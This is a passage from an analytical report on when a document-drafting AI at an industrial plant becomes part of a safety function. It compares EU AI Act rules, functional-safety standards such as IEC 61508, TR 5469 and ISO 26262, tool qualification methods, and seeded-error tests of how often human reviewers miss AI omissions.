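| AI Act, critical infrastructure | The AI directly protects the infrastructure | Nothing in principle, though some examples lean on the operator | Probably not caught, because the AI only supplies information |
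| AI Act, Article 6(3) exemption | An Annex III system has a procedural, improving, pattern-detecting or preparatory task | Not enough by itself | Not needed; if it were, reformatting would probably qualify |
| SCHUFA | Someone draws strongly on an automated output about a person | Nothing, if the signer nearly always follows the output | Does not apply; by analogy, caught if engineers sign almost any draft |
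| FDA decision support | The clinician cannot independently review the basis | Helps if the signer has the means and time to disagree | Does not apply; by analogy, exempt if the engineer has the old procedure |
| OMB high-impact AI | The output is a principal basis for a federal decision that affects safety | Nothing | Does not apply to a private plant; by analogy, caught |

Of the laws in the table, only the AI Act could apply directly to a drafting AI at a European plant, and it most likely doesn't. This is because of what the AI is for and where it is placed, and has almost nothing to do with the engineer's approval. A plant that cites the Act to argue that human review keeps its AI out of the safety function would be relying on an argument that the Commission rejects.

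The drug inspectors' draft Annex 22 similarly treats only applications with a direct impact as critical. FDA did not need a test of influence in the Purolea letter, because its rules make the quality unit responsible for specifications and procedures whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### Influence and undetected error

All of these tests concern either what the AI is for or how much it influences a person. The tool standards concern whether an error could go unnoticed, and more influence doesn't necessarily mean more unnoticed errors. Suppose engineers at one plant keep 95% of the wording of every draft, one draft in 10,000 contains a serious error, and reviewers miss four in ten of these errors. At another plant, engineers rewrite half of every draft, but one draft in 50 lacks an important step, and reviewers miss four in ten of these omissions. The AI has far more influence at the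 first plant, but only 0.04 faulty procedures per 1,000 go into use there, compared with eight per 1,000 at the second.

The disagreement appears in one of the European Commission's examples, in which a human worker supervises an AI that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid, for instance for 15-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that a malfunction "could mislead both external and internal actors", affect the stability of the grid and so disrupt the electricity supply. It still doesn't classify the AI as high-risk, because of the "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm".

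An engineer applying the logic of ISO 26262 would start the assessment from the same facts. The forecast can introduce an error that matters, so its impact is TI2, and its rating depends on how reliably the supervisor or a later step would catch a bad forecast. (A live forecasting system is not strictly a tool, so its developers might have to meet the more demanding rules for components instead.) The Commission does not consider in this example how often the supervisor would notice a bad forecast. Elsewhere, the draft advises taking into account any backup system that could prevent the harm, which is the closest it comes to tool error detection.

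### The case for intended purpose

Legislators had good reasons to build the Act around the provider's intention. A company has to know its duties before it sells a product, when it knows what the product is for but not what each customer will do with it. An authority can check the intention against manuals, contracts and advertisements. The European Commission notes that the provider has much less control over a classification based on consequences, which depends on how the system behaves and what it is exposed to. For example, the developer of a word processor could not trace every document that people might write with it.

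The European Commission also tries to stop providers from abusing this control. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. This matters for plants that draft with an ordinary chatbot. DLA Piper reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. A customer who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

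Relying on intended purpose is a weakness because an error's effects do not depend on anyone's intentions. The provider intended the AI that dropped the valve check to help someone write, and the plant used it as the provider had described. Neither the provider nor the plant changed the AI's purpose, so neither acquired any high-risk duties, even though the trip was disabled.

The rule can also favor the wrong product description. A vendor that advertises its product as preventing dangerous mistakes in procedures comes closer to declaring a safety function than one that promises to halve the time engineers spend on paperwork. Yet the second vendor's customers may well read the AI's drafts less closely.

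## Where the line falls, tested on hard cases

Two plants can use the same drafting AI and depend on it to very different degrees. One uses it to tidy up meeting minutes, while the other uses it to show operators which of 200 alarms matter as the pressure in a vessel rises. To tell these uses apart, an engineer has to work out how text can be part of a safety function.

### Acting on a text and building on it

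In the final draft of the definitions for the first edition of IEC 61508, IEC (1997) notes that a person can be part of a safety-related system, which carries out a safety function. IEC gives the example of someone who receives information from a programmable device and could "perform a safety action based on this information". The system also includes all the hardware, software and supporting services the function needs, including power supplies. In the draft third edition, IEC still says that a person can be part of such a system.

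If an operator has to switch off a heater to keep a vessel from bursting, that action is the safety function, and whatever prompts the operator to act serves as a sensor. An AI is part of a safety function in the strict sense when a person's action is the function and the AI's text supplies the information the person acts on.

Most drafting affects a safety function less directly. An AI belongs to the function in the tool sense when it shapes the design, procedure or argument the function depends on. The calibration procedure that lost its valve check is an example. The trip acts without anyone reading the procedure, but it works only if the technicians had a good one. The IEC definitions cover this under systematic failure, which has a definite cause and recurs until someone changes that cause, for example by correcting operational procedures or documentation.

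IEC's draft of the new software part uses the term "safety-related software" for software inside a safety-related system and software that helps develop one. On a narrow reading, this still excludes the AI that rewrote the calibration procedure, because the plant had finished developing the trip years earlier.

An emergency procedure that an AI drafted last year is harder to classify, because an operator acts on its text in an emergency but the AI is no longer running. Similarly, a compiler's output runs inside the system, but engineers treat the compiler itself as a tool, so the tool sense fits better here too. The practical difference between drafting in advance and drafting during an upset is the time available to catch a mistake. Several people may read a procedure in the weeks before its first use, whereas an operator who reads an AI's text during an upset has a minute or so to review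 it and act on it.

### Usage levels for AI

ISO and IEC drew a similar distinction in TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical edition of it. It offers a classification with six usage levels:

| Usage level | What the AI does | Invented example at the pressure vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system and can decide automatically | Decides when to cut the heater's power |
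| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system but cannot decide automatically | Diagnoses faults in the pressure switches |
| B1 | Helps only in development, and automated decision-making is possible | Generates the trip's software |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and automated decision-making is not possible | Drafts the requirements for a manual shutdown |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Controls the heater, which changes how often the trip has to act |
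| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Forecasts electricity prices on a separate network |

The A levels correspond roughly to the strict sense and the B levels to the tool sense. None of the definitions mentions a person who approves the AI's output, so a signature alone would not lower an AI's level.

The scheme doesn't quite fit the calibration procedure. The plant wrote the procedure after development, which seems to rule out B1 and B2. Level C is the nearest fit, but according to a note it includes AI whose failure "is not critical to the level of acceptable risk", and the missing valve check disabled the whole trip. TR 5469 also offers no method for AI in "information for end users", which IEC ranks below safe design and protective devices for reducing risk.

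TR 5469 also rates the technology on a second scale. Engineers can develop and review Class I AI using existing safety standards. Class II AI needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. Deep learning models, including language models, are more likely to be Class II or III. In 2024, there was therefore no accepted way to use a Class III model at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing ways of reducing risk are enough for any class, and the AI may even keep learning in service, which gives designers a strong reason to claim that level.

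*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) argues that its AI only helps operators understand how hydrogen is spreading, while the safety function belongs to an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic. The shutdown system would work without the AI. But if operators respond to the predictions, bad ones could let hydrogen build up and trigger the shutdown more often. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C, so C looks like the better classification.

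TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will set requirements. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI, and AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. Verification was not in the scope of TR 5469, and adding it could bring in AI that checks documents. ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety applications, mentions an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Siddique objects that this part lacks any model of how an AI's output affects its users' thinking.

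TS 22440 was still under development in October 2026, according to the hydrogen paper. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, had closed on 11 April, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 already depends on TS 22440, because Part 1 applies to Class II software only in combination with the specification's extra requirements.

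### Three questions about a draft

The following test combines the error tracing used in tool qualification with the concept of dependence and the rule that a protective layer counts only if it is independent. No standard contains this test.

1. Can a wrong or missing statement in the draft reach something that a hazard control relies on?
2. Does the person credited with catching the mistake get the facts from the draft?
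3. Would a later barrier stop the mistake without relying on the draft?

The AI is outside every safety function if no mistake in its text can reach a hazard control, which here means any equipment, procedure or human action that prevents an accident or limits the harm. It can also stay outside if a reviewer with independent facts or a later barrier stops any mistake that could reach one, but the plant then has to show that this check works and keep it in place. Otherwise, the AI is part of the safety function in the strict or the tool sense, and the function's integrity level determines how much assurance the AI needs.

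A reviewer with independent facts can still miss errors, as Biro's physicians showed. The source of the facts determines whether a review can earn credit, but a plant needs a measured miss rate to know how much credit to give it.

The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 comes close to addressing this question when it distinguishes direct from indirect verification of a tool's output. Verification is direct if it does not depend on any other software tool. It is indirect if it does, or if it happens after someone has integrated the output with other parts of the system. An engineer who compares the new procedure with the old one on paper verifies it directly, while one who looks only at the changes highlighted by a comparison program verifies it indirectly. But an engineer who reads only the AI's draft, using no other software, would also be verifying it directly, even if everything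 they know about the job comes from that draft.

Here is how the test sorts eight common uses:

| What the AI writes | Can a mistake reach a hazard control? | Does the reviewer get the facts from the draft? | Would a later barrier stop it independently? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrections | Rarely, if one reverses an instruction | No, the author knows what the text should be | Not usually needed | Outside |
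| Results of a document search | Yes, if the search misses a relevant record | No for records it finds, yes for records it misses | Sometimes, if a colleague knows the records | Outside for what it finds; tool sense if staff treat an empty result as evidence |
| Meeting minutes | Only if they are the sole record of a safety action | No, the people present remember the meeting | Usually, if someone is already responsible for the action | Outside |
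| Incident report summaries used for trending | Yes, if trends determine what the plant tests or repairs | Yes, unless analysts reread the reports | Seldom | Tool sense |
| A maintenance procedure | Yes | Not if the reviewer works from the old text | Possibly, if a separate procedure requires a test | Tool sense, unless the review or test stops the mistake |
| An alarm summary read during an upset | Yes | Yes, if the operator reads only the summary | Yes, if there is an automatic trip | Strict sense if the plant counts on the operator's response |
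| A section of a safety case | Yes, if it justifies operating the plant or removing a safeguard | Partly | Only if the regulator works from the original evidence | Tool sense |
| A reply to a patient | Yes, if the patient relies on it to decide whether to seek urgent care | No, the physician has the patient's message | Seldom | By analogy, strict sense for urgent symptoms, because physicians miss too many errors |

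Incident summaries can hide the cause of a repeated fault, though they may look like the least dangerous item in the table after the minutes. Suppose five reports over two years describe a pressure switch that did not respond, and each mentions in passing that a technician found the isolation valve shut. The AI summarises each one as "switch did not respond; returned to service", which is true but omits the valve. An analyst who counts five switch faults may order better switches, while technicians go on leaving valves shut. The automatic trip offers little protection against this mistake, because the analyst was counting faults to find out whether the trip's switches were still responding.

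### An alarm summary during an upset

Adelard mentions summarising plant data in response to operators' queries as a possible nuclear use of generative AI. An alarm summary is a borderline case because people could reasonably call it either a convenience or part of the protection.

In the earlier example with a separate alarm, the alarm and operator together fail one time in ten, so the trip has to act about once in a hundred years. Suppose the plant adds an AI that turns a flood of alarms into a short paragraph. The AI leaves out the high-pressure alarm in a share *u* of upsets, and an operator who reads only the paragraph then does nothing. When the alarm is in the paragraph, alarm and operator still fail in a share *f* of cases. The overall probability of failure is

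*u* + (1 − *u*)*f*

If *u* and *f* are both 0.05, this comes to 0.0975, almost the same as the one in ten without the AI. The operator responds more reliably to the shorter text, but the AI's omissions offset that improvement. The plant's figures look unchanged, but about half of the remaining failures now come from the AI. If an update raised *u* to 0.30, the layer would fail one time in three, and the trip would have to act about once every 30 years.

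Omron's *In What Ways Do I Need To Consider The Impact*, which draws on IEC's explanatory pages, lists "human failure to respond effectively to alarms" as something to consider for a protection system. But an operator who responds correctly to a paragraph that omits the alarm has not made a mistake that more training would fix.

Whether the AI is part of a safety function depends on the function. It is not part of the trip, which has its own switches and acts regardless of what the AI writes. But if the plant's risk calculation assumes the operator will stop nine out of ten pressure rises, the AI is part of the operator's layer of protection in the strict sense.

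The plant could take the AI out of the safety function by giving the operator's response no credit in the risk calculation. The AI would then affect only how often the trip has to act, as at level C. But the plant would lose a tenfold reduction in risk, about one integrity level, which another layer might then have to provide. It would be cheaper to have a fixed program always show the alarms that the risk calculation relies on and let the AI summarise the rest. The operator would then see the high-pressure alarm even if the AI left it out.

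### The same software in a busier month

An AI that converts calibration procedures can become part of the safety function, or stop being part of it, without any change to the AI itself. Suppose an engineer has 30 hours a week to review converted procedures. At ten procedures a week, each gets three hours. A typical old procedure has 60 steps, and finding each one in the new draft takes two minutes, so a full comparison takes two hours. The engineer has time for this and gets the facts from the old text. If the plant has tested this comparison and found that it catches missing steps, the AI is outside the safety function.

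Then a planned shutdown approaches, and the manager asks for 40 procedures a week. That leaves 45 minutes for each, which is not enough for the comparison. The engineer reads only the draft, corrects what looks odd and signs. The engineer now relies on the draft for the facts, and nothing later in the process would reveal a missing step, so the AI has become part of the safety function in the tool sense.

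Under the earlier illustrative figures, an independent review misses an error in 0.2% of procedures, or about one faulty procedure a year at ten procedures a week. A highly dependent review misses one in 1.1%, so at 40 procedures a week the plant puts a faulty procedure into use every two or three weeks. Most of the increase comes from the weaker review, and the rest from the larger number of procedures.

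A plant's software change controls would not detect a change in the time available for review, because the model, the instructions and the person signing all stay the same. A plant that classifies an AI as outside the safety function because its output is reviewed therefore has to make the hours available for that review a condition of the classification, and reassess the AI when the workload changes.

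Siddique argues that qualifying an AI tool for safety engineering is not enough, and that the tool's effect depends entirely on how people use it, not on how capable it is. That is too strong, because his own formulas include the share of hazards the AI detects, and a model that never dropped a step would be safe even in the busy month. But he is right about the pressure to reduce effort. He reports that some vendors and consultants promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 percent, and a manager who has paid for such a saving will expect to see it.

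One arrangement Siddique recommends is to limit the AI to formatting, templates and similar tasks while people do all the reasoning about safety. He warns that this works only if the two kinds of work stay strictly separate. They did not stay separate when the AI reformatted the calibration procedure.

The plant could keep the AI outside the safety function during the busy month by adding a later barrier, such as a test of the switches at the vessel's actual pressure. The instruction for this test would have to be in a separate procedure that the AI had not rewritten. If it were the last line of the calibration procedure, the AI could drop it along with the valve check.

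### Textbooks, templates and junior engineers

By these three questions, many things count as part of a safety function. An engineer who takes a formula from a textbook relies on the textbook for the facts. A template without a heading for isolation valves may lead its users to forget them. A junior engineer can leave out the valve check as easily as an AI can, and the senior engineer who signs the junior's draft may depend on it just as much. One could object that the test is too broad, because a category that includes everything an engineer reads gives a plant no guidance.

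Engineering already treats textbooks and templates as things that can cause accidents, and has ways to deal with them. Once one of a textbook's thousands of readers finds an error, the publisher can correct it for everyone. A plant approves a template once and then controls changes to it. In both cases the text stays the same between uses, so earlier checks remain valid. An AI writes a new text each time, so although a thousand good drafts are evidence of how often it makes mistakes, the next draft is still unchecked.

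A junior engineer is the closest comparison to a drafting AI because both write a new text each time. The standards address this through rules on competence and checks by a second person. For the third edition of IEC 61508, IEC also lists new requirements on how independent the people who carry out functional safety assurance must be. A junior engineer is therefore inside the safety function in the tool sense, and the plant must already provide assurance of their work. The test puts a drafting AI in the same position.

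The two may need different evidence. Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into domain knowledge, knowledge of the standards, operational experience, understanding of the context, and judgement. A current model might well beat a junior engineer on the first two, which an examination can test. Siddique argues that the other three develop as people see how their predictions turn out in practice, and he leaves open whether an AI can acquire them. A junior engineer who forgets the valve check once and is corrected by a technician will probably remember it for years, but an AI without a record of that conversation may omit the check again the next day.

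The objection is partly right. Competence rules rely on qualifications and years of experience, and few plants know how often their competent engineers leave out a step. A plant that demands a measured error rate from an AI but accepts a CV from an engineer holds them to different standards. If a fair trial showed that the AI omitted fewer steps than the engineers, and that reviewers caught its omissions at least as often, its lack of a training record would not be a good safety reason to exclude it.

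The standards also offer less guidance where a person is part of the safety-related system. IEC says in the draft third edition that it does not consider human factor requirements for the design of these systems in detail. The definition includes an operator who reads alarm summaries, but an engineer would find little guidance on how to assure the operator's role.

The test also has no clear limit. An engineer might ask a chatbot how to isolate a pressure switch, then write the procedure in their own words. A wrong answer could affect the trip just as a faulty draft could, so the test would count the chatbot as part of the safety function. But the plant has no AI draft to review and probably no record that anyone asked. It can only rely on the engineer to check the manual, as it does when a colleague gives informal advice.

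## What it would take to qualify a drafting AI

If a drafting AI is part of a safety function, the plant can keep a check that reliably stops the AI's errors, or qualify the AI and check less. The accepted ways to qualify a tool come from work on compilers and test programs, and all of them are hard to apply to a language model.

### Four methods from the car industry

ISO 26262 offers four methods for qualifying a software tool. Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes the evidence behind each one, and TASKING, which sells compilers, lists where the standard highly recommends them.

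| Method | Evidence | Highly recommended for | Main obstacle for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Earlier use for the same purpose under similar conditions | ASIL A and B; ASIL C at TCL2 | Models change often, and users may not notice errors |
| Evaluation of the development process | The supplier followed a suitable standard | ASIL A and B; ASIL C at TCL2 | What the model writes depends on training, not on a written design |
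| Validation | Tests show that errors do not occur or that something detects them | ASIL C at TCL3; ASIL D | Nothing defines a correct draft, and the output varies |
| Development to a safety standard | The supplier built the tool to a standard such as IEC 61508 | ASIL C at TCL3; ASIL D | Nobody has an accepted way to do this |

Conrad, Munier and Rauch, in *Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262*, mention a 2004 guideline for C programmers that treats the number of users, together with the bugs reported over the last 6 to 12 months, as a sign of a tool's stability. This works only if users notice the bugs, so a chatbot's huge number of users may not show that it is reliable. Users soon complain about a compiler that crashes, but they can go years without noticing that a procedure lacks its valve check.

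An assessor could examine how a vendor tests and releases its models and review the ordinary code that retrieves documents for them, but the model itself is harder to assess. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) quotes a report from Europe's aviation regulator, which found that in machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". An assessor can't trace a sentence in a draft back to a line in the design. For the same reason, developing the model to a safety standard isn't realistic at present.

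Validation is the most promising method because the plant can do it without the vendor's help. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, explains that the tests have to run in the user's environment, with the exact configuration used in production. He estimates that a coding-rule checker needs thousands of tests and a compiler tens of thousands.

Compilers also have a vast range of inputs. Bagnara counts 112 points on which a 1999 version of C lets each compiler choose its own behaviour, which allows more than 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) dialects. A tester can fix the dialect through the compiler's settings and then look up what each program should do, but has no such reference for a drafting AI, which accepts any text with any instructions.

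The tests are harder to interpret because the AI's output varies between runs. Suppose it omits the valve check from a particular procedure in one run out of 20. One run has a 5% chance of revealing this, five runs have a 23% chance, and it takes 59 runs to reach 95%. The plant also can't tell whether the test material was in the model's training data. If it was, a good score may only reflect memory. The plant can reduce this risk by testing with old procedures that it has never published or sent to a vendor.

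### Writing down what the tool must do

In aviation, the user first writes tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do in the user's process. Under the older standard DO-178B, according to Conrad and colleagues, the user of a verification tool then ran test cases to show that the tool met these requirements under normal conditions.

For the calibration procedures, one requirement might be that the new text keeps every action from the old one, in the same order and with the same person responsible. An engineer can test a draft against that much more easily than against a requirement that the draft be "clear and complete." Writing the requirements is useful even if the plant never qualifies the AI, because it shows which of the plant's expectations are testable.

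LDRA's *Beyond TÜV* recommends DO-330 to other industries, partly because IEC 61508 requires "appropriate mitigation measures" against tool errors without explaining what they are. However, DO-330's levels are a poor fit for a language model. A plant could plausibly do the testing for TQL-5, but a drafting AI that can omit a step would need a stricter level, which requires evidence from the developer.

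### When the supplier changes the model

Qualification applies to one version of a tool. According to Zietsman's summary of the DO-330 rules on reuse, the user doesn't have to requalify a tool if the tool, its requirements and its environment all stay the same. If only the environment changes, the user has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the user must requalify it, but can use an impact analysis to decide which of the old evidence still applies. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also requires qualification of each new version, and Conrad and colleagues note that this can build on evidence for an earlier one.

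An impact analysis works well for a compiler update whose release notes list only one changed optimisation, but poorly for a retrained model, because retraining can affect any sentence the model writes. The plant would have to run all its tests again, which is practical if a program can score them.

The plant also has to know when the model has changed. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, points out that users cannot currently check which model produced an answer, and that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money. Anthropic is developing cryptographic proofs that would let a provider commit to a model and prove that each answer came from it. With such a proof, the plant would know that a draft came from the model it had tested, although the draft could still be wrong. A plant could also run a model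 with downloadable weights on its own computers and leave it unchanged for years, but it would miss improvements in newer models.

### A small checker behind the AI

A plant can avoid qualifying the AI by checking every draft with a program that is easier to qualify. Validas, a company that sells tool qualification services, distinguishes testing a tool from testing each of its outputs. According to a note below Iskande's article, ISO 26262 covers this option only implicitly, through the TD rating, which could improve if the user checks the output directly. Work on the third edition of IEC 61508 aims to make the option more explicit.

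Anthropic and the start-up Theorem did this for software on a large scale (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many inputs to see whether it crashes but can never try them all. For 123 open-source libraries, they turned the tests' expected results into mathematical statements about the compiled code, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, and that the work took a few weeks.

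Rocq, a program for formal proofs, has a core called the kernel that checks each proof against the rules of logic. If Claude writes a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it and Claude can try again, so the result doesn't depend on Claude being reliable. In the terms of the tool standards, Claude is an unqualified tool whose output the kernel verifies, so the kernel is the tool that needs qualifying. It is far easier to qualify than Claude because it follows fixed rules and always gives the same answer for the same proof.

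Users of the proofs still have to trust more than the kernel. The proofs are about a model of a RISC-V chip running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other kinds of bugs. The Ethereum Foundation lists the specification among the things people have to trust when they rely on any such proof.

One tester examined how much these limits matter in lean-zip, a compression program with proofs written in Lean, a system similar to Rocq. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the result that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code, but the tester found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. According to kirancodes.me, one was in the module that opens archives, which had no proofs, and the other was in the runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

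A proof can be valid and still prove the wrong statement. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files for OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem their paper claimed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the difficult part.

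### Which parts of a procedure a program can check

Prose has no kernel, but parts of a procedure have a definite right answer:

| Part of the draft | What a fixed program can do | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Part numbers and valve labels | Look each one up in the equipment list | Whether it is the right valve for the step |
| Set points and units | Compare them with the approved record | Whether the record is right |
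| Steps from the old procedure | Confirm that each numbered step has a counterpart | Whether the new wording means the same |
| Mandatory checks | Confirm that an approved sentence appears unchanged and in the right place | Which checks should be mandatory |
| Hazards and safety arguments | Confirm that each claim has a reference | Whether the list is complete and the reasoning sound |

Suppose the plant numbers every step of the old calibration procedure, the AI must attach these numbers to the steps in its draft, and a program confirms that no number is missing. If the AI attaches the valve check's number to "return the switch to service", the draft passes even if it omits the valve check, much as the files that proved a different theorem passed their check.

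A safer design would not let the AI word the valve check. Engineers could mark the check as protected, and a program could insert the approved sentence word for word while the AI rewrites the text around it. Reviewers would soon rely on the program and stop looking for missing checks, which resembles criterion 2 in aviation. The plant would therefore have to qualify the program, but a few hundred lines of ordinary code are much easier to test than a language model.

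Somebody still has to choose which steps to protect. VentureBeat describes a customer of Theorem with a 1,500-page specification. Theorem's system reduced it to a few hundred lines that a computer could run, then used them to check 16,000 lines of new code, which the customer deployed without reading. People can review a few hundred lines properly, but they also have to judge whether those lines omit anything important from the 1,500 pages.

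### A narrower task, with sources

A plant can also give the AI a narrower task, since a tool's rating depends on how it is used. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, gives the example of a simulator, which is rated TI1 if engineers use it for a quick look at a design before testing it on real hardware, but TI2 if the simulation replaces some of the hardware tests. Similarly, an AI that may only rearrange existing steps needs less evidence than one that writes new steps from a manual, provided something enforces the restriction.

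The plant can then require a source for every statement. According to Zietsman, DO-178C requires every piece of code at the most critical software level to trace back to a requirement, and every requirement to trace forward to code and tests. A citation in a draft is a backward link, which helps a reviewer find invented or altered facts. To find the missing valve check, the reviewer needs a forward link from each step in the old procedure to its place in the new one. Drafting tools that advertise citations usually offer only backward links.

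*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes a design that could provide both. A database would link each requirement to its implementation, verification, evidence and relevant ISO 26262 clause, and a language model would draft safety documents from these links. A program could then look for requirements that no document mentions.

The evidence that linking drafts to their sources reduces undetected errors is mostly indirect. In the Idaho study, Microsoft's tool worked from the design documents and still got the containment leak limit wrong. A reviewer who followed a link to the right page could have found this error in a minute. In the trial by Acosta and colleagues, where the software highlighted every abnormal finding, the final reports had no more errors than reports written from a template. But the trial was small, and it tested highlighting rather than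 links to sources. Links might even make reviewers less careful, because a sentence with a reference looks as if someone has already checked it. A plant could test this by giving reviewers the same faulty drafts with and without links and comparing the miss rates.

### Qualifying the person with the tool

Drapeau proposed in August 2026 that drug companies qualify one person to use one version of one system for one defined task, against criteria set in advance, instead of trying to validate a language model on its own. If any of these changed, the company would have to reassess the qualification. It would also have to show first that the system can do the task. This goes further than clauses 3.3 and 10.5 of the draft Annex 22, which call for training, monitoring and records of the reviewers.

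Drapeau models qualification on the test that drug factories use for sterile production. Operators carry out all their usual tasks but run the filling line with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug, and any contamination grows in the liquid. The room, the equipment and the people pass or fail together. Drapeau has seen a test fail because of an operator's technique when the equipment was fine.

The car industry has a similar precedent. In 2009, MathWorks had TÜV SÜD assess one of its code generators under a draft of ISO 26262. Conrad and colleagues, who worked for the two companies, report that the code generator was rated TCL1 if the customer followed a complete set of prescribed tests and reviews, and TCL2 if the customer followed only part of it. The rating therefore depended on both the program and the workflow, though much of that workflow was testing rather than reading.

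Drapeau, who advises companies on this kind of qualification, wants them to test whether a reviewer can detect a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about a cause, a model that has gone beyond its intended use, and an altered fact under realistic time pressure. These are much better criteria than "understands AI risk". But the list doesn't include a missing step, so a plant would have to add it. Drapeau also doesn't say how many errors a reviewer should have to catch.

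### Three hundred seeded errors

To measure a reviewer's miss rate, a plant can seed drafts with known errors. Suppose the reviewer misses each one with probability *m*, independently of the others. The chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from ln 20 ≈ 3. A reviewer who catches 30 out of 30 could still have a miss rate of 10%. It takes about 300 without a miss to show that the rate is no higher than 1%, and more if the reviewer misses any:

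| Seeded errors missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Seeded errors needed to show 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,050 |

A reviewer needs a true miss rate well below 1% to pass reliably. Even at 0.5%, a reviewer has only a 22% chance of catching all 300.

The errors also have to be independent. If a test puts ten errors in each of 30 procedures, a tired reviewer may miss several in the same document. With a correlation of 0.2 between errors in one document, the 300 errors are worth only

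300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 107

independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.8%. The result also applies only to the kind of error tested. A reviewer who catches 300 wrong part numbers may still overlook missing steps.

This is a lot of work for one person. In the earlier example, a full comparison of one procedure takes two hours, so 300 test procedures with one error each would take 600 hours, or 20 weeks at 30 hours a week. If the plant instead put an error in one of every ten drafts in normal work, an engineer who reviews ten drafts a week would need nearly six years to review all 300 errors. The vendor would probably update the model before the test was over, and the plant would then have to reassess the qualification under Drapeau's rule.

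The plant can save much of this work by testing the model's mistakes separately from the reviewers' ability to catch them. An engineer's ability to find a missing step by comparing two texts probably depends little on which model dropped it. After an update, the plant could test the new model on old procedures and retest the reviewers only if the model makes new kinds of mistakes. It could also pool the reviewers' results. If ten reviewers each catch 30 out of 30 errors, their average miss rate is at most about 1%, but any one reviewer's rate could still be as high as 10%.

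Many plants won't need to show a miss rate as low as 1%. In the earlier example, a miss rate of 10% let through two faulty procedures in 1,000, and a test with 30 seeded errors and no misses is enough to support that rate. A plant that finds two in 1,000 too many could use the same test to work out how much its model or its reviewers need to improve.

### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for more than 20 years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, the machine immediately displays a message. In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied whether the results could be used to assess individual screeners. They recommended using a large, representative library of threats and collecting results over time, because short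 periods give too little data.

Experiments on this kind of search suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in simulated baggage images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained a tool, and 30% when only one in 100 did. A plant that puts serious errors in half of its test drafts could therefore greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch them in ordinary work, where perhaps one draft in 50 has one.

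Seeding can also improve performance. In 2013, Wolfe and other colleagues reported a study of 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who detected more threats when threats were common. After a session with many threats and full feedback, they also did better once threats became rare again. Engineers might benefit even more, because they otherwise seldom learn what they missed.

Good results with projected images don't guarantee a secure checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government teams had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. By then, screeners had worked with projected threats for years. The teams tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so 67 out of 70 isn't a miss rate for X-ray images. But the result is a reason not to rely on a test that covers only one step and only the threats in its library.

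For a plant, the hardest part is making the seeded errors realistic. A person who deletes a line may leave a gap in the numbering, and reviewers will learn to look for gaps. The most realistic errors are the AI's own, but if 2% of drafts are faulty, the plant would have to check 15,000 drafts thoroughly to collect 300 faulty ones. The plant could instead have the model remove a chosen step and rewrite the surrounding text to hide the omission. It would also have to keep varying the seeded errors, or reviewers could learn to recognise them and still miss real ones.

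In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to software to estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors and also find 18 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, and the reviewers missed two. This works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, the estimate will be too low.

A planted error in a live document is also dangerous. A procedure with its valve check deliberately removed could reach a technician, whereas a gun projected onto an X-ray of a bag is only an image. The plant would need a register of planted errors and a fixed program that blocks the release of any document that still contains one.

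### Checking everything by hand

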